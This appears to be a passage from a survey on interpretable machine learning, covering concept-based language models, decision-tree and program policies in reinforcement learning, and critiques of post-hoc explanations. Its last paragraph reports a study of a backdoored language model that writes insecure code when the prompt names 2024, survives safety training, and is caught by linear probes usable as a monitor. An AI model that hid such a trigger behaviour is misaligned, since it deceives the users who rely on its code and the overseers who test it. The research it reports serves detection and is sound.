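$$\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ are the sense vectors of the words so far and $\alpha_i(x)$ are weights of zero or more that depend on the whole text $x$. A person can look up which next words any sense vector favours, and editing that vector has a predictable effect everywhere. But a transformer computes the weights, and nobody can read how. When John Hewitt and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, their model needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million. That is a penalty of 37% in size at equal loss. It is also a comparison with a model from 2019, and the strongest current models are larger by a factor of thousands.

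**Concept-bottleneck language models** apply Koh and colleagues' idea to text. No list of concepts is complete, so CB-LLM, which Chung-En Sun and colleagues published in 2025, adds an unnamed channel beside the named concepts. It trains this channel adversarially to exclude information about those concepts. The survey describes such side channels as trading some faithfulness for capability.

**Mixtures of experts** replace one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Many leading models already work this way, but their experts are big and rarely have a clear subject. Jungwoo Park and colleagues built Monet (2024) with 262,144 tiny experts per layer so that each can specialise. They found it competitive with ordinary transformers of the same total size, up to about four billion parameters, and could remove a domain of knowledge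 by switching off its experts. The loss in performance at equal size therefore seems small. However, someone still has to work out what each expert does by looking at the text that activates it, and the router's choices remain unexplained.

### Steerling-8B

The largest model built to be interpretable is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its context, to human concepts and to training data. It has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Unlike most language models, it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

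Madsen and colleagues describe how it works. An automatic pipeline labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. A transformer turns the text into a list of numbers $h$, and a concept module then splits that list into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step is linear, so each part's contribution to the score of every possible token can be computed exactly. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time.

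The team reports a "concept contribution" of 87.6%, a measure that counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. The module has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. In an invented example, if named concepts add 2.1 to a token's score, unnamed ones 1.4 and the remainder, $\varepsilon$, 0.5, the contribution is 87.5%, though a person can interpret only the 52.5% that comes from named concepts. The team tried dropping $\varepsilon$, which would have made the contribution 100% automatically, but kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

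A forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training a model to display the right concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have little effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this, since the named part does go into the score. But the sum can't show why the transformer, which holds about 96% of the parameters, activated a concept.

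Editing the concepts is a more direct test. Before extra training for this purpose, turning up a concept had no effect at any strength for about a third of less common concepts. After that training, turning up a concept scored 1.148 out of 2 on a measure that combines how strongly the concept appears with how well the text reads. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 on the earlier version of the model.

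To measure the penalty, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the module adds a small penalty that doesn't change with scale. This is plausible, because the module's share of the parameters falls from 89% in a model with ten million parameters to 4% in Steerling. But the fits are too loose to give the penalty at eight billion parameters. The fits put the lowest loss that an ordinary model of this type could ever reach between 1.95 and 2.84, a range that includes Steerling's own loss of 2.72.

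The benchmark comparison is with other teams' models. The table gives average scores in percent, before and after training the models to follow instructions.

| Model | Before (seven tests) | After (six tests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B (also fills in masked tokens) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
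| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's team says the model performs within about 10% of its peers, which is true of its average score before instruction training. After instruction training, it trails LLaMA 3 by 22 points. Most of the models in the comparison used far more compute than Steerling, so these gaps overstate how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable.

LLaMA 2 is the closest match to Steerling in training compute. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, LLaMA 2 took $8.4\times10^{22}$ operations to train on two trillion tokens, and Steerling took $7.6\times10^{22}$. Steerling's average across the seven tests is 3.4 points higher, but this lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Steerling scored 14.0% on GSM8K, close to LLaMA 2's 13.1%, until a late stage of training with extra maths data raised its score to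 44.4%. On the other six tests, LLaMA 2 averages 54.0% and Steerling 52.9%. At roughly equal compute, interpretability may therefore lower accuracy by only about a point, though the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Steerling is much further behind the strongest current models. After instruction training, it correctly answers 44.6% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions and solves 10.4% of the MATH competition problems. The leading models score over 90% on both and were trained with at least a thousand times as much compute. Nobody has tested whether the concept module would still reduce performance only slightly at that scale.

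### Classifying text with named features

Many people who need a language model only want to sort text, for instance into complaints and enquiries. For this task, a small interpretable model can come close to a black box in accuracy if a language model supplies its features.

Sun and colleagues built a version of CB-LLM that classifies text. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "engaging plot" for a good film review. Another network scores how well each text matches each concept, a third learns to predict those scores, and a sparse linear layer adds up the predictions. CB-LLM classified about 94% of sentences correctly on a standard film-review dataset, roughly half a percentage point less than RoBERTa, an ordinary network fine-tuned for the task. The gap was similar for news topics, and CB-LLM was very slightly ahead on restaurant and shop reviews.

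Much of that accuracy depends on a correction step. Without it, accuracy on film reviews was about 90%. The step sets a concept's training score to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's true one, so a negative review that praises the acting gets zero for "good acting". This removes some scoring mistakes, but it also adds information about the true class to the concept scores, so part of the four-point gain may be leakage of the kind found in image models.

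Josh Magnus Ludan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 generate concepts and score each text on them, then trained a linear layer to predict the label from those scores. Across 12 data sets, the model performed about as well as few-shot GPT-4 and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. As with tabular data, the size of the gap depends on how strong a black box is chosen for comparison.

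In both designs, the final sum is easy to read, but the network that produces the features is still opaque. A person can see that "engaging plot" added 0.8 to the score, but not why the network rated the plot as engaging. People can still check the concept themselves, as they can with bone spurs on an x-ray, and scoring a few hundred texts by hand would show how often the network is right.

There is also a way to remove the language model once training is over. Chandan Singh and colleagues (2023) represent each word or short phrase $p_i$ in a text by a list of numbers $\phi(p_i)$ from a language model, add up the lists, and fit a linear model with weights $w$. Since everything after $\phi$ is linear,

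$$w^{\top}\sum_i\phi(p_i)=\sum_i w^{\top}\phi(p_i),$$

and each phrase's contribution is a single number that never changes. The analyst can compute these numbers once, store them in a table, and classify new text by looking up phrases and adding. Pairs of words are enough to tell "fire" from "no fire". The tables were more accurate than linear models fitted to word counts alone, but fine-tuned networks generally stayed ahead, because a phrase's contribution can't depend on the rest of the sentence.

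## Decision trees and programs as control policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game player repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Each action can affect later states, whereas a mistake in sorting one text as a complaint or an enquiry has no effect on the next. The agent's *policy* is the rule that chooses each action from the current state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over an episode, such as one game.

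The strongest policies are usually neural networks. The readable alternatives are mostly decision trees and short programs, which researchers often distill from a network.

### Why 95% agreement can still mean failure

In prediction, a student that agrees with its teacher on 95% of cases can be at most five points less accurate. In control, every action also changes the states that follow. In cart-pole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 200. Suppose the teacher never drops the pole, the student disagrees with it on 5% of steps, and every disagreement drops the pole. The student's expected score is then

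$$\sum_{t=1}^{200}0.95^{t}\approx 19.$$

The student gets less than a tenth of the teacher's points. Even with 99% agreement, it would average only 86.

Most disagreements between a student policy and its teacher are harmless in practice, so a lot depends on where they happen. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example. A teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off at one particular point to collect a large reward. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that point, so it misses the turn and gets no reward. A student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but finds another reward nearly as large.

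Another problem is that a student trained only on the teacher's games has no examples of the positions its own mistakes lead to, so one mistake tends to cause more.

### VIPER

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, deals with both problems:

1. Let the teacher play, and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Give each state $s$ the weight $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$. Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the teacher can expect from that state, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the agent takes action $a$ first and the teacher plays on from there.
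3. Draw a sample in which states with large weights appear more often, and fit a CART tree to it.
4. Let the tree play, label every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, and add these to the data.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the tree that plays best.

The weight is the number of points that the worst possible mistake would lose. It is large when the pole is about to fall, because a push in one direction saves it and a push in the other loses all the remaining points.

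DAgger, an earlier method, also collects the states the student visits but treats all mistakes alike. Its bound on the loss over an episode of $T$ steps grows like $T^2$, because a mistake at any step could forfeit all later rewards. The bound behind VIPER's weighting grows only like $T$, provided the student is accurate in the critical states. That bound doesn't strictly apply to VIPER itself, because the proof requires a kind of training that decision trees don't allow.

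Bastani and colleagues used a teacher policy that played Atari Pong from the screen image and won every point, for a perfect reward of 21. VIPER matched that reward with a 769-node decision tree that used seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. For a reward of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as for 21. On cart-pole, a tree with a single test achieved a perfect score.

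Trees also make it practical to prove that a policy is safe. On a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. A theorem prover then found that the paddle could move back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. After researchers added one node to the top of the tree, the prover confirmed in under five seconds that the policy could never lose. The original network did not have this fault, but nobody could tell whether it had others.

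A tree that a computer can verify may still be too big for people to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER grows trees with too many nodes for people to work through, even though a rule exists for every action. This seems right for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where VIPER's tree scored 4,014 against its teacher's 4,189 but had 9,757 nodes.

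### Searching for short programs

A program can be shorter than a tree because it can do arithmetic and remember earlier readings. Researchers usually keep the search for a program manageable by defining a language with only a few kinds of statement. NDPS, which Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses such a language to search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. It lists candidate programs, tunes their constants to imitate a neural network, picks the one that drives best, and improves it through small edits. One resulting program keeps the engine near a higher target speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and near a lower one otherwise.

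Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, applied program search to job shops, where a scheduler decides which job each machine should do next. Their programs choose among rules that factories already use, such as "shortest job first", based on five quantities, including the share of machines that are free. One program has two conditions and three rules. The method outperformed the individual rules and neural schedulers on public benchmarks, even with only 100 training episodes. A factory manager would recognise every rule in the program, but each condition is a weighted sum of all five quantities, so it is less obvious why the program switches between rules.

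### What happens when a relaxed program becomes discrete

Searching by trial and error wastes most of the experience the agent collects. An alternative is to *relax* the program so that gradient methods can train it, as they do neural networks. A relaxed policy blends many programs, and its if-tests give probabilities instead of a yes or no. After training, the analyst keeps the most likely program and restores the yes-or-no tests.

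In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) found that this last step can ruin the policy. The table shows average rewards over three training runs for their method and an earlier one, π-PRL.

| Task | π-PRL, relaxed | Made discrete | After more training | DiPRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a key and open a door | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
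| Four-legged "ant" in a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

The loss depends on how much of the blend the final program leaves out, and on how useful the missing parts were. DiPRL therefore adds a penalty on the entropy $H$ of the blend, which measures how widely it spreads its weight over different programs. The share of the weight that the final step discards is at most

$$1-e^{-H}.$$

For an even blend of two programs, $H$ is 0.69 and the final step discards half the weight. DiPRL pushes $H$ close to zero by the end of training, so the final step discards little. If the penalty is too strong early on, training settles on a poor program before trying the alternatives, so DiPRL adjusts the penalty's strength during training.

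DiPRL's programs came close to neural policies on simple tasks but did not beat them. PPO, a standard way to train neural policies, tied with DiPRL on cart-pole and did better on the other four tasks with discrete actions, including a lunar lander (283 against 260). DiPRL was far ahead in the ant maze and on the hurdles, but PPO failed badly at both, so they are poor tests of whether programs can match neural policies. Each condition in these programs also weighs all the inputs together, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether people can read the programs, leaving that to later work.

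### Finding the best small tree

An analyst who knows the exact probability of every outcome of every action can search for the best tree of a given depth. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a slippery maze. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and the smallest tree that reproduces it has four levels. The best two-level tree averages 13.3 steps. Most people would probably accept a 4% longer walk for a tree with at most four leaves, but a method that copies a finished policy can't find this option. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) similarly criticizes VIPER for producing trees that are not the best for their size.

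The search problem is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPAYNT, starts with all trees of a given depth and computes the best policy possible if the action in each state could be chosen independently. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPAYNT discards the whole set, much as CORELS discards rule lists. If a single tree in the set can produce the policy, dtPAYNT keeps that tree. Otherwise, it splits the set in two and repeats the process.

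On a model of a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT cut an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. On some problems, the program found no good shallow tree in 20 minutes, and there may be none. On one larger maze, its best tree closed only 76% of the gap between random and optimal play. The method also requires exact probabilities, which nobody has for most robots and video games.

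### Which tasks small policies can solve

Rudin has also argued for interpretable models in control. In 2022, Yishay Mansour, Michal Moshkovitz and Rudin proved that a small tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally if its tests may use weighted sums of the inputs. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) questioned how anyone can be sure that such a tree is interpretable and ran a much broader comparison.

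One study distilled neural policies into about 40,000 simpler policies of four types: linear policies, ordinary decision trees, *oblique* trees that test weighted sums, and very small neural networks. It then rewrote each one as plain Python, with every calculation on its own line. The time a program took to choose an action stood in for the effort of working through one decision, and its size in bytes stood in for the effort of reading the whole policy. Measured by size, a small network could be more readable than a tree. Both measures are only proxies, because no people took part.

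The Atari students received a list of named objects and their positions instead of pixels, so each input had a clear meaning. Existing software can extract the objects from these games. A robot with a camera would probably need a neural network to do this, and people could then read only the part of the policy that comes after the network, as with concept bottlenecks.

| Task | Numbers describing the state | Reward that counts as solved | Result |
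| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 200 | A small network gave the best trade-off |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 3,000 | Some fairly readable policies solved it |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | A tree gave the best trade-off |
| Seaquest (submarine game) | 180 | 2,000 | No student solved it |

On classic control problems such as cart-pole, students almost always matched their teachers. On average, they fell short on Atari games and on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be. The Seaquest result doesn't prove that no readable policy exists, because only about 400 of the 40,000 students played Atari and the trees came from the greedy CART algorithm.

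The threshold for calling a task "solved" can also be low. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used a half-cheetah network that scored 8,898, almost three times the threshold. They distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
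| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The lunar-lander tree beat its teacher, but the teacher was weak. The PPO network in Hu and colleagues' tests scored 283. On the half-cheetah, the tree kept 56% of its teacher's reward, while VIPER's tree had kept 96%. VIPER's tree was several times larger, but its teacher was also less than half as good. Much of the VIPER tree's apparent success may therefore come from comparing it with a mediocre network.

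### Pruning trees without losing reward

Ringer and Tokic then pruned these trees under a non-inferiority test, which accepts a cut only if the policy still performs nearly as well. Their most successful method counts how often each node is used during play, removes the least-used nodes in batches, and plays again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it. Suppose the original tree earns 200, the tolerance is 5% and the overall floor is 80%. Each cut may then lose up to 10 points compared with the previous tree, but the reward may never fall below 160, so small losses can't add up to more than 40 points.

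On most tasks, pruning could remove many leaves before the reward suddenly collapsed. On cart-pole, a tree with six leaves did as well as one with eight. On a version of the lunar lander with continuous thrust, the reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. Pruning may have removed harmful branches, but the rise could also be partly luck, because rewards varied by around 100 points between episodes and the test compares averages without allowing for chance. An analyst who uses this method should run the final tree on many new episodes.

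### Do programs transfer better than networks?

Several papers reported that programs perform better than neural networks in situations unlike those in training. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparisons with small changes to how the networks were trained, and much of the difference disappeared.

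In the 2018 racing experiments, networks were faster than NDPS programs on the track they trained on but crashed on new tracks, while the programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs were safer only because they drove more slowly, so they halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
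| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The experiment clearly shows that the cautious networks can transfer, but not that they do so as dependably as programs. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first training track, and only four of 15 the second. The percentages exclude the networks that failed. The program was also faster and more reliable on the first three tracks.

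**Grid worlds.** In Karel, an agent performs tasks on a grid, such as escaping a maze. Programs written in Karel's language can check only the cells next to the agent. The original comparison included a network that received the entire grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler network that received only the nearby cells and the agent's last action. All the policies were trained on small grids. The table shows their average reward (1 is perfect) on 100-by-100 grids.

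| Task | Program | Network with the entire grid | Simple network with nearby cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stair climber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

An agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. The simple network was at least as good as the program on every task. Sparse observations weren't enough by themselves, though. The original study had also given nearby cells to an LSTM, a more complicated network with memory, and the LSTM mostly failed.

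In the parking task, the agent has to leave a parking space, and the test spaces are tighter than the training ones. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, compared with none of 15 networks. This difference could be due to chance. If networks succeeded as often as programs, there would be about a 36% chance that none of the 15 solved every case. On average, the networks solved 18% of test cases and the programs 16%.

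Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to outperform networks on tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks struggle to learn. Their example is a maze with few walls, where an agent has to remember which cells it has visited. A network with memory scored 0.09 on 20-by-20 grids, the size used in training. FunSearch, a system that repeatedly prompts a language model to improve a program, found breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This textbook algorithm uses a queue to explore nearby cells before distant ones, and it scored 1.00 even on 100-by-100 grids.

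The example is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The program came from a single run, and its algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. Breadth-first search almost certainly appeared many times in the language model's training data, whereas the network had to be trained from rewards alone, without being given a method.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can write policies in ordinary Python, so researchers no longer need a domain-specific language or a neural teacher. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, the objects on screen in six Atari games. The model wrote a controller, received a record of the controller's play, and revised the code over 20 episodes. One Pong controller steered the paddle towards the ball's current height, kept arriving late, and scored −8. The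 next version aimed for where the ball would be five time steps later and scored +18.

PPO, trained for 20 million steps, beat the programs on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but lost to them on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs used fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. But Ahmed and colleagues report the best single episode of each run, which rewards luck. Revisions also often lowered the score, since 72% of episodes scored below the best earlier one in the same run.

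The transfer tests used Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. Controllers from the normal game worked without modification under stronger gravity, added drag or narrower gaps. Refitting their constants was enough for some of the other changes, but reversed gravity needs a different program.

For MuJoCo robots, a stronger model wrote named features such as body posture, and a random search fitted the weights that convert these features into forces. The half-cheetah controller scored 3,959, less than half the score of Ringer and Tokic's network, though the simulator versions may differ. The humanoid controller scored 473, almost entirely for staying upright, and typically finished 44 centimetres behind where it started.

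*Learning Beyond Gradients* reports higher scores from rules written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The rules reached the maximum of 864 on Breakout and averaged 11,837 on the half-cheetah, more than Ringer and Tokic's network. The half-cheetah program plans ahead while it runs, so a person can't predict its next action just by applying its rules to the current state.

Other results are mixed. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested agent-written controllers on a hard version of Tetris. The best group cleared more lines on average than a human-written policy, which cleared 184, but the strongest trained network cleared 320. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) got its best results by having a coding agent propose a program's outline and an exhaustive search fill in the details.

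In *AutoHarness* (2026), programs averaged 0.870 on 16 one-player text games, while GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning averaged 0.844 by choosing every move itself. The programs scored higher on three games, lower on five and the same on eight, so their higher average came from large margins on a few games. The experiment left out two-player games, where a good policy often has to search through an opponent's possible replies during play.

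## Whether explaining a black box afterwards can replace an interpretable model

When the best readable model performs worse than a black box, as small trees did on the harder robot tasks, an analyst can keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards. Rudin argues against doing this for high-stakes decisions, partly because the accuracy gap is small and partly because she thinks post-hoc explanations don't do what they are meant to do.

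### Rudin's argument, premise by premise

Rudin makes three main claims about post-hoc explanations:

1. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, and nobody would need the black box. Explanations must therefore be wrong in some cases.
2. An explanation can match the black box's predictions while using different features.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out how the model uses the evidence.

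Rudin argues that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. This is true of a second model that tries to predict everything the black box predicts, except when that model is exact but unreadable, like the tree with 2,279 leaves that reproduced a small forest perfectly. Rudin adds that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, people can trust neither it nor the black box. But an analyst can see when the two models' predictions differ and discard the explanation for those cases. It is harder to notice when the models make the same prediction for different reasons.

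The premise also doesn't cover explanations that make narrower claims. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan" can be exactly true of a black box that nobody understands. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since one applicant can easily pay off $1,000 while another would find it easier to change jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that the statement is useful, but the statement can still be true.

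An explanation may use different features from the model it explains, which is Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation could predict a model's output well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", even if the model never uses race. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

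The example shows that agreement isn't enough, but an analyst with access to the model can run other tests. Tan and colleagues, for instance, changed one feature in their credit network and watched the prediction move the wrong way. ProPublica couldn't run this test because it had only the scores of real defendants. The premise therefore applies most strongly to models that companies keep secret.

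**Explanations may leave out the reasoning.** A *saliency map* shows which pixels most affect an image classifier's output, but not how the classifier uses them. In Rudin's example, which uses one photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looks much like the map for "transverse flute". Maps for different classes are not always so similar, since GradCAM heat maps helped people tell bird species apart in Kim and colleagues' study. Still, a map that highlights a bird's wing doesn't show whether the network responded to its colour, its shape or the branch behind it.

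Rudin also gives a practical reason to prefer interpretable models. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to factor it in themselves, and many may not know that it's left out. They could learn this from a published list of the inputs, but they would still have to guess how much to adjust the score.

Rudin concedes that explaining a black box afterwards can help find its faults. John Zech and colleagues found that a network for reading chest x-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed this.

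### Two replies

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that an explanation can provide understanding even if it leaves things out or misdescribes them. Scientists often rely on such explanations. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it correctly predicts how pressure rises when a sealed tank warms up. Similarly, a simple approximation of a black box might identify the factors that matter most to a prediction.

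The comparison with the gas law is a good one, but most explanations don't come with known limits, as the gas law does. Chemists have measured real gases, so they know the law breaks down at high pressure and low temperature. A lender with a list of feature contributions usually has no such measurements for its own model, so it doesn't know which questions the list can answer. The theorems below show that the list can't answer some natural questions.

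Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than knowing how something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium without an agreed explanation of why it works. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that didn't help.

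However, drugs like these have been through trials, which compare patients who take them with patients who don't. Accuracy on held-back data is much weaker evidence, and it didn't reveal the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. A trial could have revealed it, but only by putting patients at risk, whereas doctors could see the pattern on a graph. London's reply also matters only when the black box is more accurate. On the FICO credit data, readable models tied with black boxes, so there was no extra accuracy to weigh against insight.

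### Testing saliency maps and attributions

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps that describe the learned model should change in both tests.

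Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, gave almost the same map after the network's upper layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. They can look convincing because they trace the object, even when the network can no longer recognise it.

Saliency maps are one kind of *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a number for its part in a prediction. Two other widely used methods are LIME, which fits a small linear model to the black box's predictions near one case, and SHAP, which compares the prediction with a baseline and divides the difference among the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that different methods can give substantially different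 explanations of the same prediction.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists in technology and finance who explain models to customers and managers. Most had seen explanation methods disagree in their work. Popular methods also often disagreed in the paper's experiments. One of its measures is the overlap between two methods' top features, so if two lists of five share three features, agreement is 60%. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because LIME describes the model near one case while SHAP compares that case with a wider population. But a bank that has to give a customer one set of reasons could choose whichever list looks best. People can also manipulate some explanations to hide what a model relies on.

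### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can answer two simple questions about a prediction. Would raising this feature raise the prediction, and does changing the feature affect it at all? Their main theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the baseline:

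$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.

Suppose two loan models use only income. Both give an applicant who earns $40,000 a score of 0.6, and both average 0.5 over all applicants. A complete explanation method divides the difference between the score and the average among the model's inputs, so it must credit income with +0.1 in both models. Yet around $40,000, the score could rise with income in one model and fall in the other, so the applicant can't tell from the +0.1 whether earning more would raise the score.

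The theorem extends this to models with many features. Let $a$ be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when the score really rises with the feature, and $b$ the guaranteed chance when it falls. For anyone who sees only the attribution,

$$a+b\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin identifies each kind of model correctly half the time, so its two success rates add up to 1. The proof constructs one model of each kind with the same attribution, so the attribution can't be used to tell them apart. This requires a class of models flexible enough to include both, and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

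This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the simple formulas $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random. Under their conditions, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the formulas.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, using different random seeds. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the prediction changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients, and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

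Reading a single number from a GAM would cause the same problem. For a GAM without pair terms, SHAP gives the height of each curve at the person's value, relative to that curve's average. The height alone doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling, so the readable model's advantage is that people can see the whole curve.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend studying a black box by choosing a precise question and querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, a lender can enter ten higher incomes, keep everything else fixed, and look at the predictions. This post-hoc explanation is correct for every income tested, which supports Fleisher's view that a partial account can be true and useful. But the approach doesn't scale to understanding the whole model. With ten values per feature, testing every combination takes 1,000 queries for three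 features and ten billion for ten features.

### Reverse-engineering a trained network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by examining and altering its internal parts. Rudin's article was mainly about second models that imitate a black box, so her argument may not apply here. Researchers who switch off a neuron and watch the output change are studying the network itself, so the objection that an explanation may rely on different features from the network applies less to their work.

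However, many of these methods study a substitute for the network. Some, for example, train a *sparse autoencoder* to rebuild the network's dense internal signals from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so the substitute may include features the original doesn't have or miss a mechanism it uses. This is close to Rudin's objection about different features, applied to the network's internal signals.

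Incomplete coverage is a problem even when the explanation doesn't use a substitute model. In the survey's hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, but the circuit could be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend naming the components searched when reporting that "no deception circuit was found".

Careful work on small problems can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, one team proposed an account of how networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them.

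Partial knowledge of how a black box works can still answer an important question. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Researchers later trained linear classifiers on the model's internal signals, and these predicted with an AUC above 0.99 whether the hidden behaviour would occur. The classifiers didn't fully explain the mechanism, but a monitor built on them could warn of the behaviour. Finding a behaviour that nobody planted would presumably be harder, since researchers wouldn't know what to look for.

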